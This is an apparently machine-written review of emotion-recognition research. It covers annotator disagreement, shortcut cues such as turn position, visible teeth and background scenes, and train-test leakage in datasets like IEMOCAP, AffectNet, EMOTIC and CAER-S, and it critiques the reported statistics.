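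Chun and colleagues compare the best model's accuracy of 25% with "54% human majority agreement". But 54% is the share of scenes with a two-to-one vote and does not measure how often a person is right. The students who labelled the scenes matched the final label 61% of the time on average, but this overstates human accuracy because their own votes helped decide that label. Two students who labelled the same scene agreed only 32% of the time. A new annotator would probably match the final label somewhat more often than that, so the best model is less accurate than people, but by a much smaller margin than the published comparison implies.

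Chun and colleagues argue that the disagreement is systematic. In 38 of the 94 scenes with three different answers, the students still agreed on whether the feeling was pleasant, unpleasant or neutral, and in 34 of those 38 they all considered it unpleasant. However, most of the scenes are unpleasant. If each student independently rated 71% of these scenes as unpleasant, all three would do so in about 36% of them, which matches the observed 34 of 94. Chun and colleagues also found that 31.4% of disagreements were between neighbours on a standard wheel of emotions, compared with 28.6% expected by chance. The difference is only 17 pairs out of 608, which could also be due to chance.

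Some of the disagreement is probably noise. The students had no practice round with feedback, and they labelled 60 scenes in about an hour as coursework. An introductory overview also referred to the listener's emotion, although the task was to label the speaker's. Different students labelled each type of scene, so agreement might be lowest for deflection scenes partly because of who labelled them.

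The list of options can also create disagreement. In one deflection scene, a colleague asks Jamie about data missing from his slides, and Jamie responds by offering everyone donuts. Two students chose "surprise" and one chose "anger". Embarrassment would be a natural answer, but it was not on the list.

A single agreement score cannot separate these causes. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026) argues more generally that agreement statistics do not measure a single underlying quantity. Researchers can learn more by asking the same annotators again some weeks later. If someone answers "joy" the first time and "sadness" the second, the first answer may have been a slip. If annotators keep their answers, and a new group splits the same way, the text probably supports more than one reading.

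Appraisal ratings can show what people disagree about. In Crowd-enVENT, one writer felt joy after mastering a song on the guitar, and all five readers answered "pride". Their appraisal ratings were close to the writer's, so they apparently understood the event the same way but chose a different word for the emotion. In the funeral example, both the readers' labels and their appraisals differed from the writer's. Written explanations can also reveal whether an annotator misread a sentence or assumed something the text left open.

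Whether the disagreement belongs in the labels depends on what the dataset measures. If the target is felt emotion, the person who organized the funeral was proud, and the five readers were wrong. Their answers show how misleading the text is, but a model should not get credit for copying them. If the target is perceived emotion, the readers' answers are the data, and a majority vote discards some of them. *Revisiting Modeling and Evaluation Approaches in Speech Emotion Recognition* (2025) criticizes majority voting in speech datasets for this reason. *CEI* measures perceived emotion because its speakers are fictional and never felt anything.

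*Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* (2026) proposes soft labels, which keep the spread of annotators' answers. This requires enough annotators to estimate the spread. Suppose 60% of all readers would call a speaker angry and 40% would call her sad. Three readers chosen at random would all agree 28% of the time, and five would all agree 9% of the time. When they did, the soft label would not show that readers are divided.

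Models are not yet a good substitute for a larger group of annotators. Sun and colleagues ran four of the smaller models repeatedly on the same stories and checked whether their ratings varied most on the appraisals that divided the human observers. The rank correlation was at most 0.20. Telling the models to answer as people of particular ages, backgrounds and personalities made little difference. Supplying written explanations raised the correlation for three of the four, but the highest was only 0.28.

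## Conversations in which position and wording predict the answer

Suppose Leila tells her flatmate Omar that she spent the whole weekend painting her bedroom. He says it looks great. She asks whether there was any post, and Omar tells her that the landlord has written to say they have to move out by March. "You can't be serious," Leila says.

Researchers use conversations like this for two tasks. In emotion recognition in conversation, a model labels the emotion of each turn, such as anger for Leila's last remark. In emotion-cause pair extraction, the model matches each emotional turn with the turn that caused it, here Omar's news about the letter. A turn can also contain its own cause, as in "I'm fed up, I've failed my driving test again."

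A program that always chose the previous turn would get the second task right. It would not need to reason about covert cues, even though the letter upsets Leila only if she wants to stay. A program could take a similar shortcut in the first task by repeating the emotion of nearby turns.

### Finding the cause without reading the text

Researchers first measured the position shortcut in Chinese news stories. *An Experimental Study of The Effects of Position Bias* (Ding and Kejriwal, 2020) examined a standard dataset of 2,105 extracts, each with one clause marked as emotional. The cause of the emotion was in the clause just before the emotional one 54% of the time and in the emotional clause itself 24% of the time. Ding and Kejriwal wrote a program that picked a clause at random, weighted only by how often causes occur at each position. Its F1 was 54.3%, compared with 56.0% for the best of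 four older methods that used the text.

When Ding and Kejriwal balanced the positions, the program's F1 fell to 24.0%, and that of three neural networks fell from 68–76% to 39–54%. The networks still beat the program, so they must have used something in the text. The balanced dataset had only 779 extracts, which may explain part of the networks' drop.

In *Position Bias Mitigation*, Yan, Gui and colleagues (2021) swapped clauses so that the usual position no longer indicated the cause. Three existing models lost between 23% and 32% of their F1 on average, though swapping clauses can also make a story harder to follow. Yan and colleagues note that in a later dataset of conversations, only 25–27% of causes came immediately before the emotion.

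### Direct causes and the evidence around them

In *They Are Not the Same*, Pan, Xia and Chan (May 2026) ask whether a model that finds the cause of an emotion has explained it. They distinguish a direct cause, which triggers the emotion, from context, which helps a reader understand the emotion without triggering it. The letter is the direct cause of Leila's anger. Her weekend of painting is context because it helps explain why the news is so unwelcome. Her question about the post is neither a direct cause nor context.

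Most datasets for this task have only two labels, "pair" and "non-pair", so the painting must count as either a cause or irrelevant, though it is neither.

Pan and colleagues relabelled 86,075 pairs of turns from IEMOCAP, a collection of scripted and improvised conversations between actors. They labelled 8,635 pairs as direct causes, 4,346 as context and 73,094 as neither. Of the pairs originally labelled as causes, 90.9% remained causes. Of the context pairs, 805 had previously been labelled as causes and 3,541 as non-pairs.

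A language model drafted the labels, and members of the research team reviewed the cases most likely to be wrong. In a blind check of 330 pairs, three annotators from the team agreed with each other 82% of the time on average. But 70,649 of the non-pairs were labeled as such by default, so the dataset may be missing some context.

Even models trained on all three labels performed poorly on context pairs. M³HG, which had the highest macro-F1 of these models, recognized 34% of the context pairs and labelled 55% as non-pairs.

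### A test with nearby turns and matching words

Pan and colleagues then tested four models trained on the original two labels. One, RoBERTa, used only the transcript, and the others combined it with sound, images or both. Each model scored every pair from 0 to 1 for how likely the candidate turn was to be the cause. Some unsupported candidates were close to the emotional turn and shared words with it. The test compared their scores with those of two kinds of supported candidate that lacked these advantages. The table gives the ranges across the four models.

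| | Nearby non-pairs with shared words | Distant direct causes | Context originally labelled "non-pair" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of pairs | 1,489 | 92 | 854 |
| Average distance in turns | 0.3 | 9.6 | 4.5 |
| Word overlap | 0.78 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Average score | 0.29–0.30 | 0.14–0.15 | 0.11–0.12 |
| Share accepted as causes | 28–29% | 11–12% | 7–9% |

All four models gave the unsupported candidates the highest scores. Pan and colleagues conclude that a high score can reflect a convenient answer instead of good evidence.

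However, the average distance is 0.3 and distances are whole numbers, so about 70% or more of the unsupported candidates must be at distance zero, where the candidate is the emotional turn itself. The typical mistake was therefore to treat "You can't be serious" as the cause of the anger it expresses, rather than to pick an irrelevant remark nearby, such as the question about the post. This mistake is more reasonable than it looks, because 38% of turns paired with themselves in the relabelled data are direct causes, compared with 10% of all pairs.

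The low scores for context are also unsurprising, since the models had learned from labels that marked these pairs as non-pairs. The distant direct causes are better evidence of a weakness. The models accepted only about one in nine of them, though there were only 92 such cases.

In another comparison, Pan and colleagues matched each context pair with a non-pair that had similar distance, word overlap, speakers and emotion. The models still scored the context pairs higher, but only by about 0.02. The models apparently detected some of the supporting evidence, but it had little effect on their scores.

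### Predicting the models' answers from structure

Pan and colleagues also trained probes to predict the four models' answers. The probes' features included the distance between the two turns, their positions in the conversation, their lengths, the number of words they shared, the emotion labels and whether the speakers were the same. The probes received no text, sound or images.

| Model | Accept or reject: AUC | Accept or reject: accuracy | Score: R² | Score: rank correlation |
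|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (text) | 0.855 | 79.6% | 0.282 | 0.548 |
| Text and sound | 0.851 | 80.1% | 0.295 | 0.605 |
| Text and images | 0.850 | 79.1% | 0.269 | 0.462 |
| Text, sound and images | 0.833 | 78.8% | 0.263 | 0.562 |

The AUC is the probability that the probe ranks a random pair the model accepted above a random pair it rejected. Guessing gives 0.5, so 0.83–0.86 is a strong result. Accuracy is less informative because, if the models accepted about 11% of pairs, the same share as in the original labels, a program that always predicted "reject" would be right 89% of the time.

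R² is the share of the variation in the models' scores that a probe explains. It was 0.26–0.30, so at least 70% of the variation was unexplained. The probes could predict fairly well which pairs a model would accept, but much less well how confident it would be.

As with any probe, this shows only that a model could give many of the same answers without understanding what anyone said, not that the tested models did. Real causes tend to appear close to the emotions they produce, so a careful human reader's answers would also be partly predictable from distance. The probes also had some information about meaning, because they used emotion labels that people had assigned after observing the conversation.

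Training the same probes on human answers would be a useful comparison. If the probes predicted the models' answers much better than people's, the models would probably be relying too heavily on structure. Pan and colleagues don't report this, but they did train a classifier to choose among the three new labels from distance alone. Its macro-F1 was 48.3%, almost equal to the 48.8% of a RoBERTa model trained on the same labels. The distance classifier was better at finding direct causes (an F1 of 47.4% against 40.3%) and context (22.0% against 17.2%), while RoBERTa was better on non-pairs. M³HG reached 58.0%, so distance can't explain all of the better models' performance.

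Pan and colleagues claim only that a high score is evidence that a model can find triggers, not that it has explained the emotion. They explicitly deny that their results show models ignoring the evidence. In another of their tests, deleting the candidate turn lowered the models' scores, especially when that turn was a direct cause, which suggests that the content mattered.

### Copying the emotion of neighbouring turns

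The turns around a target utterance can help a model label its emotion by describing what happened or just by revealing the mood of the conversation. In *Utterance-level Dialogue Understanding*, Ghosal, Majumder and colleagues (2020) separated these effects by replacing the neighbouring turns with turns from unrelated conversations. They replaced ten turns on each side in IEMOCAP and five in DailyDialog, a collection of short everyday conversations.

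| Neighbouring turns | IEMOCAP, weighted F1 | DailyDialog, macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 41.2% |
| Unrelated, same emotions | 59.9% | 30.1% |
| Unrelated, different emotions | 38.9% | 27.7% |

On IEMOCAP, replacing the events in the neighbouring turns hardly changed the model's score as long as the emotions stayed the same. If Leila's conversation were in that dataset, an angry exchange about a lost suitcase might have helped the model as much as the landlord's letter. Ghosal and colleagues call this label copying. A simpler network that received no neighbouring turns scored 51.1%, so giving a model neighbours with the wrong emotions was worse than giving it none.

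Removing everything the other person said even raised the IEMOCAP score slightly, from 61.7% to 63.7%. In Leila's case, that would remove the cause of her anger. On DailyDialog, by contrast, unrelated turns with the same emotions lowered the score by 11 points, so copying the emotion of the other turns was not enough.

Newer systems also do worse when a speaker's emotion changes. In *Dual-Scale State-Space Modeling*, Wen, Tseng and Chen (2026) tested a model that uses only sound. On IEMOCAP, it was right 79% of the time when the speaker's emotion was the same as in their previous turn and 59% when it had changed. On MELD, the figures were 66% and 42%.

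When Wen and colleagues retrained the model without the component that links a speaker's successive emotions, accuracy on IEMOCAP rose to 61% for turns in which the emotion changes and fell to 77% for the rest. The component therefore seems to account for about 4 points of the 20-point gap. Turns in which the emotion changes may also be harder to label.

Emotions also persist outside these datasets. A person who is furious now will probably still be furious a few seconds later. *SCoPE* (Kaplan and Wermter, 2026) deliberately gives a model each speaker's emotional history and reduces the history's influence when the model expects a change in emotion. This raised average accuracy on IEMOCAP from 72.6% to 74.6%. The speaker's history is a valid cue, but it is least useful when new information, such as a letter from a landlord, changes how someone feels.

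### Which emotions language models get wrong

In *Exposing Weaknesses in Emotion Recognition in Conversations* (September 2026), Ben Khalifa, Bezançon and colleagues tested four language models without training them on the datasets. They gave the models every turn before the one to be labelled. The table shows the F1 for each emotion in MELD, a dataset from the television series *Friends*.

| Emotion | LLaMA 70B | Qwen 32B | GPT-OSS 120B | Mistral 7B |
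|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Joy | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Surprise | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| Anger | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Sadness | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Disgust | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Fear | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Published macro-F1 | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Average of the seven scores | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.42 |

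The last two rows should be identical, but they differ for Qwen and GPT-OSS. Their published scores equal the total divided by eight instead of seven. This could happen if a model sometimes gave an answer that wasn't on the list and the scoring program counted it as an eighth emotion. Such answers might also explain Qwen's zero for joy, since the model may have written "happiness" instead. If so, part of its low score is due to word choice rather than a failure to recognize joy.

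On DailyDialog, macro-F1 ranged from 0.323 to 0.410, and no model scored above 0.16 for fear. On EmoryNLP, another dataset based on *Friends*, the published range was lower, at 0.228 to 0.309, although all four of those figures have the same averaging problem. EmoryNLP's labels include "peaceful" and "powerful", and no model scored above 0.12 for either.

Errors were common in turns with negations or exclamation marks, at around 45–50% on DailyDialog. Ben Khalifa and colleagues suspect that ambiguity causes these errors. The errors may also occur because fewer of these turns are neutral, the label that models get right most often.

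To check for ambiguity, the researchers had four people relabel 200 turns from each of these datasets and from IEMOCAP. Counting the original label, at least four of the five labels matched in only 35% of cases. The researchers then tested eight models and counted an answer as correct if it matched any of the five labels. A model's error rate is therefore how often it chose an emotion that no annotator had chosen.

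| Dataset | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| DailyDialog | 3% (Qwen 32B) | 19% (LLaMA 8B) |
| MELD | 7% (Gemma 27B) | 21% (LLaMA 8B) |
| EmoryNLP | 7% (Gemma 27B) | 26% (LLaMA 8B) |
| IEMOCAP | 12% (Gemma 27B) | 30% (Mistral 7B) |

Unlike ordinary accuracy, this rate separates answers that at least one person found plausible from answers that nobody did. It suggests that many of the models' apparent errors are defensible.

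The test is lenient, though. If five annotators choose five different emotions from a list of seven, a random guess is right 71% of the time. A model can also do well by frequently answering "neutral", which annotators often choose. Ben Khalifa and colleagues don't report how a program that always answered "neutral" would score, or how often one annotator's answer matched none of the others'.

The study measures error but does not show whether the models used context, because they always received the earlier turns. If a model labels Leila's last remark "anger", it may have used the news about the flat, or it may associate "You can't be serious" with anger. A counterfactual edit could distinguish these explanations. If Omar instead tells her that the landlord is halving the rent, the same words express delighted surprise, and a model that still predicts "anger" has probably relied on the phrase.

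## Photographs of faces in which visible teeth predict the answer

A broad smile usually shows the teeth, so a model trained on photographs can learn to associate teeth with happiness. But people also show their teeth when they scream, snarl or cry. *Reading Smiles* (Tsangko, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues, 2025) examined how this overt cue affects vision-language models, which take in images and text and answer in text.

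### Teeth in AffectNet

AffectNet contains more than a million face photographs from internet searches in six languages. Tsangko and colleagues used 3,500 of them, 500 for each of seven labels. One annotator marked whether each photograph showed teeth, with no category for partly visible teeth.

| Label | Share of faces with visible teeth |
|---|---|
| Happiness | 76% |
| Fear | 66% |
| Disgust | 62% |
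| Surprise | 55% |
| Anger | 39% |
| Sadness | 29% |
| Neutral | 22% |

Visible teeth alone predict the label only weakly. A program that answered "happiness" for every face with visible teeth and "neutral" for every other face would be right 21.9% of the time, compared with 14.3% for random guessing.

### Accuracy with and without teeth

Tsangko and colleagues tested ten vision-language models and ViT-FER, a model trained specifically on facial expressions. GPT-4o had the highest unweighted average recall at 52.6%, compared with 50.1% for InternVL and 43.9% for ViT-FER. The paper's full list of models calls GPT-4o "GPT-4o-mini", so the results are probably for that smaller version. Both versions are old by late-2026 standards.

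Nearly all the models did worse on faces without visible teeth. GPT-4o's score fell from 56% to 45%, and ViT-FER's from 46% to 39%.

A simple teeth shortcut would not produce this drop. The program described above would correctly label only the happy faces among those with teeth and only the neutral faces among those without, so its average recall would be one in seven for both groups. A better sign of the shortcut would be that teeth make happy faces easier to label but sad and angry faces harder. Tsangko and colleagues do not report accuracy for each emotion with and without teeth, so readers can't check this from their scores.

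GPT-4o's average recall was 33% on faces where it reported teeth that the annotator had not seen, compared with 42% on faces where it correctly reported no teeth. It classified most of the first group as happy, including every face labelled "surprise". Tsangko and colleagues infer that GPT-4o treats teeth as a sign of a smile, and a smile as a sign of happiness.

But GPT-4o's ordinary accuracy was higher on the faces where it reported teeth that weren't visible, at 61% compared with 50%. Since it answered "happiness" for most of these faces, many must have had that label. GPT-4o may have identified a closed-mouth smile first and then inferred that teeth were showing. It was instructed to give the emotion before describing the face, which fits this explanation.

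### Eyebrows, mouths and the model's own descriptions

GPT-4o also rated each face's valence and arousal and described its features. Tsangko and colleagues used linear regression to predict the ratings from the descriptions. The table shows how much some features raised or lowered the predicted ratings, with the other features held constant. AffectNet's valence and arousal scales run from −1 to 1.

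| Feature reported by GPT-4o | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|
| Raised eyebrows | +0.64 | 0.00 |
| Lips slightly open | +0.30 | +0.08 |
| Lips fully open | +0.23 | +0.08 |
| Visible teeth | +0.08 | +0.16 |
| Wide-open eyes | 0.00 | +0.25 |
| Open mouth | −0.20 | −0.02 |
| Forehead wrinkles | −0.39 | +0.07 |

All the features together accounted for 72% of the variation in valence and 77% of the variation in arousal. Eyebrows had a much stronger association with valence than teeth did. The figures for the mouth partly cancel out, so a face with an open mouth and fully open lips gets only +0.03 (−0.20 + 0.23).

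These results show that GPT-4o's ratings were consistent with its descriptions, but the descriptions may not match the photographs. Teeth were the only feature that a person had checked, and GPT-4o was right about them 69% of the time, compared with about 50% for random guessing. The instructions also included a sample answer for a happy face with visible teeth, raised eyebrows, no forehead wrinkles and a valence of 0.85. Some of the associations in the table may come from that example.

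Even an accurate description of a face might not reveal what the model used. Huynh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Faithful Action-unit Causal Reasoning for Counterfactually Faithful Emotion Explanations* that when models explain an emotion by naming facial movements, the explanation is usually plausible but need not reflect what drove the prediction. They test this by switching off one movement in the model's internal representation and checking whether the prediction changes.

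### Teeth or stronger expressions?

Visible teeth often accompany stronger expressions, which could be easier to recognize for reasons other than the teeth. In the *Toronto Ethnically Diverse face database*, people rated happy faces with open mouths as more intense than those with closed mouths, with average ratings of 3.52 and 2.82. A model that used only the cheeks and eyes might therefore still do better on the photographs with teeth.

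A counterfactual edit could distinguish between these explanations. Suppose a photograph shows a man crying with his mouth open, and GPT-4o calls him happy. An editor then darkens his teeth without changing his lips, eyes or cheeks. If GPT-4o now answers "sadness", while people answer "sadness" for both versions, the visible teeth probably caused the mistake. Repeating this with many faces would show how often visible teeth cause such mistakes.

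*CounterFace* (2024), a set of synthetic faces for testing face-recognition systems, requires that such edits produce a natural-looking face of the same person, change the intended feature, and leave the other listed features the same. The last requirement is hard to meet when the edit opens a closed mouth, because this can change the whole expression. *Counterfactual Image Editing* (2024) describes a method that opened people's mouths without changing whether they smiled, whereas a weaker method changed both.

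*Dynamic properties of successful smiles* (Helwig, Sohre and colleagues, 2017) describes a similar test with human observers, using an animated face. The researchers varied mouth angle, smile width and the amount of teeth shown, and 802 visitors to a state fair rated the 27 resulting smiles. Showing more teeth made small smiles less pleasant and convincing but improved larger ones, except for the most extreme. The effect of teeth on people depends on the rest of the smile, so an edit that adds teeth to only one kind of face could give a misleading result.

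### People rely on faces too

People, like models, may rely on visible teeth when judging emotion. In *Beyond Smiles*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2021) showed 24 students photographs of people with neutral expressions, some with protruding upper teeth that remained visible and others with protruding lower jaws that hid their teeth. On a five-point scale, the students rated the faces with visible teeth happier (2.87 compared with 2.53), though not significantly more smiling. The study used only 12 neutral faces, and the two groups of faces may have differed in other ways.

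Han and Gratch (2025), in *Salience Adjustment for Context-Based Emotion Recognition*, build people's reliance on expressive faces into a model. They used the Split-Steal recordings of people playing the game from Yeo and Jaidka's stories about John and Bill. As Han, Hoegen and colleagues (2025) explain in *How Expression, Context and Perspective Determine Judgments of Emotion*, two players sit in separate rooms, watch each other on silent video, and compete for ten lottery tickets in each of ten rounds. If both steal, each gets one ticket.

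Han and Gratch used 100 seven-second clips of players learning the outcome of a round, 25 for each of the four outcomes. One group of observers saw only the face, another read only the rules and the outcome, and a third had both. Each clip received 20 ratings in each condition.

A computer program measured how much each player's face and head moved. For the most expressive third of the clips, 82% of the judgements based on both the face and the outcome were closer to the face-only judgements than to the outcome-only ones. For the least expressive third, about half were.

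This seems to conflict with the results of Goel and colleagues, where judgements based on the situation alone correlated at 0.865 with judgements based on both the situation and the face, compared with 0.660 for the face alone. But each of their photographs came with a detailed scenario, while the Split-Steal clips have only four outcomes, so knowing the outcome can't help an observer distinguish between the 25 players who experienced it. The Split-Steal researchers had also picked the most expressive clips for each outcome, so the 82% probably overstates how much people rely on faces in daily life.

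### Giving an expressive face more weight

Han and Gratch started from Bayesian cue integration, the formula that Goel and colleagues tested. With c for the context, it is

P(e | f) × P(e | c) / P(e)

Their salience adjustment adds a weight w, which rises from 0.5 for the least expressive face to 1 for the most expressive:

P(e | f)^w × P(e | c)^(1 − w) / P(e)

In an invented example, a player smiles after his partner steals all the tickets. The probability that he is happy is 80% based on his face alone and 10% based on the outcome alone. If happy and unhappy players are equally common overall, the original formula gives 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 for "happy" and 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 for "unhappy", or about a 31% chance that he is happy. With w = 0.9, the adjusted formula gives about 0.65 and 0.23, which raises that chance to 74%.

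The adjusted formula predicted human judgements better. When Han and Gratch used people's face-only and outcome-only ratings as inputs, the formula's correlation with the valence ratings of people given both the face and the outcome rose from 0.74 to 0.87. They then replaced the human inputs with ratings from facial-analysis systems and GPT-4o-mini's judgement of the outcome, a method Han, Yau and colleagues (2024) introduced. They also asked GPT-4o-mini to judge both sources itself, with and without a score for the face's expressiveness. The table shows each system's correlation with the judgements of people given both sources.

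| System | Face alone | Face and outcome | With adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| EmoNet (valence) | 0.425 | 0.528 | 0.584 |
| Blueskeye (valence) | 0.556 | 0.653 | 0.620 |
| GPT-4o-mini (valence) | 0.201 | 0.584 | 0.680 |
| Facet (emotions) | 0.059 | 0.238 | 0.640 |
| EAC (emotions) | 0.141 | 0.141 | 0.603 |
| LSTM (emotions) | 0.675 | 0.725 | 0.725 |
| GPT-4o-mini (emotions) | 0.511 | 0.600 | 0.661 |

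The adjustment reduced every system's average error, though Blueskeye's correlation fell. Weighting expressive faces more heavily may not have caused the improvement. Facet's predictions from the face barely correlated with people's judgements, so relying on them more should not have helped much.

The adjusted formula also makes predictions less extreme. In the example of the smiling player, it gives 40% instead of 31% even when the two sources have equal weight, because both exponents are below 1. Some of the systems may have improved because this corrected their overconfidence. Han and Gratch could have checked this by giving every clip the same weight, but they do not report doing so.

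### When an overt cue becomes a shortcut

A model should weight a cue according to how strongly it is associated with the emotion. In the AffectNet subset, 76% of happy faces show teeth, but so do 46% of other faces. Visible teeth should raise the probability of happiness from 14% to about 22%, before considering the rest of the face. A model that assigns happiness a probability near 100% because of teeth alone gives them far too much weight.

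An expressive face can also be ambiguous. Ong and colleagues note that intensely good and bad events sometimes produce similar expressions. Han and Gratch's weight depends on how much the face moves, so it would be high in both cases, even though the outcome might be the only way to tell them apart.

How much weight a model should give a smile also depends on whose judgement the label records. In a separate set of Split-Steal recordings, Han, Hoegen and colleagues compared smiles with ratings of how positive the player felt. The correlation was 0.15 for the players' own ratings, 0.21 for their partners' and 0.51 for bystanders'. The bystanders' figure is higher partly because it uses the average of ten people's ratings. Still, a model trained on bystanders' ratings may predict perceived emotion well but overestimate how much a smile reveals about felt emotion.

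Partners largely ignored a smile when the smiling player had just lost everything to them. A covert contextual cue, in this case the outcome, can therefore override an overt one. But partners weren't necessarily right to ignore the smile, because the players' own ratings gave no clear evidence that the link between smiling and feeling good depended on the outcome.

A cue that a model reasonably relies on can also become a shortcut when the model is used on new kinds of faces. In *Whose Face Is It Anyway?*, Hallmen, Kampa and André (2026) found this in five models trained on AffectNet, whose faces are mostly adult. On one set of children's photographs, the models correctly classified 69% of faces with closed mouths but only 46% of those with open mouths. Part of this gap arose because the two groups had different mixes of emotions, but 10 to 21 percentage points remained after the researchers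 corrected for that. When the models misclassified an open-mouthed child, they answered "surprise" 65% of the time.

Hallmen and colleagues then retrained only the last layer of each model, using photographs of both adults and children. In one model, the share of open-mouthed faces mistaken for surprise fell from 38% to 7% on children it had not seen. The earlier layers had captured enough information to distinguish the expressions, but the last layer had given the open mouth too much weight. The correction was specific to the dataset. When the researchers retrained the models on three collections of children's photographs and tested them on a fourth, accuracy rose by only 4 or 5 points for two models, and the other three improved little or got worse.

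## Photographs in which the background predicts the emotion

One photograph in EMOTIC, a dataset of people in everyday situations, shows a boy who looks surprised if you see only him. The full picture shows him blowing out birthday candles, and he seems happy and excited. Researchers included people's surroundings in emotion datasets to help models with cases like this. But if annotators labelled nearly everyone near birthday candles "happy", a model can learn to answer "happy" whenever it detects candles. It will then mislabel a child who is crying next to them.

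### Building EMOTIC and CAER

*Context Based Emotion Recognition using EMOTIC Dataset* (Kosti, Alvarez and colleagues, 2020) describes an enlarged version of EMOTIC with 23,571 photographs. Some came from two existing image collections and others from Google searches that combined places and activities with emotion words. Crowd workers labelled 34,320 people, choosing any number of 26 emotions for each. They saw the whole photograph, with a red box around the person, and were told to select emotions that applied "to the person in the given context". The labels therefore record perceived emotion, and the surroundings influenced them. One worker annotated each training image, and three annotated each test image.

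More than a quarter of the people have partly hidden or very blurred faces, so a model often needs other evidence. Kosti and colleagues trained some models on the person's body alone and others on the body and the whole photograph. They compared the models by mean average precision (mAP), which measures how well a model ranks people with a given emotion above those without it, averaged over the 26 emotions. A perfect score is 100. The best body-only model scored 23.9 and the best combined model 27.4. The score for sadness rose from 8.1 to 19.7, while the score for happiness hardly changed, perhaps because smiles and gestures already revealed it.

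*Context-Aware Emotion Recognition Networks* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2019) introduced a second dataset, CAER, built from 79 television shows. Three annotators labelled each clip with one of six emotions or "neutral", and the researchers kept 13,201 clips on which at least two agreed. They also extracted about 70,000 still frames to make CAER-S. The annotators heard the audio, so some labels may depend on words or tones of voice missing from the still frames.

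On CAER-S, Lee and colleagues' model was 70.1% accurate with only the face, 65.7% with the face hidden, and 73.5% with both the face and its surroundings. Context still helps newer models; *Context-Aware Academic Emotion Dataset and Benchmark* (2025) reports that it raised accuracy on the CAER videos from 75.4% to 81.8%. These gains show that the surroundings predict the labels, but a model could achieve them either by working out what happened to someone or by learning which places usually have happy people in them.

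### How strongly a scene predicts an emotion

Panda, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Contemplating Visual Emotions*, tested a neural network on a photograph of an amusement park that had been closed since Hurricane Katrina. Nine of ten students in their laboratory recognized the picture as sad, but the network classified it as "amusement" with 99.9% confidence. The network had been trained on Deep Emotion, a dataset that labels the mood of a picture rather than of a person in it. The dataset had many pictures of cheerful amusement parks and none of sad ones.

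To look for such gaps systematically, Panda and colleagues used conditional entropy, which measures how uncertain the emotion remains once you know the scene. If p is the share of a scene's images that have a particular emotion, the entropy in bits is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

If 10 of the people in a hypothetical set of 20 party photographs are happy, p is 0.5 and the entropy is 1, the maximum, so recognizing the party doesn't help predict whether a person is happy. If 18 are happy, the entropy is 0.47. If all 20 or none are happy, the entropy is 0, and a model can get every label right by recognizing the party.

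Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Context De-confounded Emotion Recognition*, applied this test to EMOTIC. They used a scene-recognition network to identify the place in each photograph and examined the 200 most frequent scene types for each emotion. About 40% of the scene types for anger and 45% for happiness had zero entropy. Yang and colleagues suggest this is partly because annotators make assumptions, such as that people among greenery are content, and partly because photographs of happy people in pleasant places are easier to find.

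### Rare scenes and rare emotions

Some of these scenes may have zero entropy by chance. A scene with one photograph always does. If a share q of all people have the emotion and the scene makes no difference, the probability that a scene with n photographs has zero entropy is

qⁿ + (1 − q)ⁿ

Suppose 5% of people in the dataset are angry. A scene with 10 photographs then has a 60% chance of containing no angry people, which gives it zero entropy. With 50 photographs, the chance is 8%. Zero entropy is less likely for a common emotion. If 30% of people are happy, a scene with 10 photographs has only a 3% chance of containing no happy people. Rare scenes could therefore explain much of the figure for anger, but they could explain the figure for happiness only if many scenes had just a few photographs.

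Yang and colleagues do not report how many photographs each scene had. If EMOTIC's photographs were spread evenly over the 365 scene types the network can recognize, each type would have about 65, so zero entropy would rarely occur by chance, even for anger. Real collections are less even, with many living rooms and few ice caves. Some of the rare scenes may also be places that the network misidentified.

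Low entropy has a similar problem even in large scenes. If 3% of people were afraid in every kind of place, each scene would have an entropy of 0.19, even though knowing the place would not help predict fear. *Towards Context-Aware Emotion Recognition Debiasing from a Causal Demystification Perspective* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), the extended version of the study, reports that 33% of EMOTIC's scene types for fear have an entropy between 0 and 0.2, but this problem makes the finding hard to interpret.

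A simple check would be to shuffle the emotion labels among the photographs and recalculate the entropies. Shuffling keeps the number of photographs in each scene and the frequency of each emotion but breaks any link between scene and emotion. If 40% of scenes had zero entropy before shuffling and 30% after, only the 10-point difference would be evidence that the places predict anger.

### Frames from the same clip in CAER-S

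A more basic flaw in CAER-S is that many of its training and test images came from the same video clips and looked almost identical, as Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) noticed in *Global-Local Attention for Emotion Recognition*. This leakage also affects speech and brain recordings. CAER-S has about five frames per clip, and researchers randomly assigned 70% of the dataset to training. If they assigned each frame separately, about 99% of test frames would share a clip with at least one training frame (1 − 0.3⁴).

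Le and colleagues made a new version, NCAER-S, that keeps all frames from a clip on the same side of the split. On each version, they trained and tested several models, including their own GLAMOR-Net, which combines the face with its surroundings.

| Model | CAER-S | NCAER-S |
|---|---|---|
| CAER-Net-S | 73.5% | 44.1% |
| GLAMOR-Net, basic | 77.9% | 46.9% |
| GLAMOR-Net with MobileNetV2 | 85.4% | 47.5% |
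| GLAMOR-Net with ResNet-18 | 89.9% | 48.4% |

Replacing the basic image-processing network in GLAMOR-Net with the much larger ResNet-18 raised accuracy by 12 points on CAER-S but only 1.5 on NCAER-S. The larger network may have helped on CAER-S mainly by memorizing clips more effectively.

Leakage probably doesn't explain the whole drop. NCAER-S is less than a third the size of CAER-S, and Le and colleagues balanced its emotions and thought its expressions were fainter. Leakage alone also doesn't easily explain the scores on the original CAER videos. Lee and colleagues' video model was 77.0% accurate on those videos, which use the same division of clips as NCAER-S. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because the video model had movement and far more frames to learn from, and always answering "neutral" would score about 35% on the videos.

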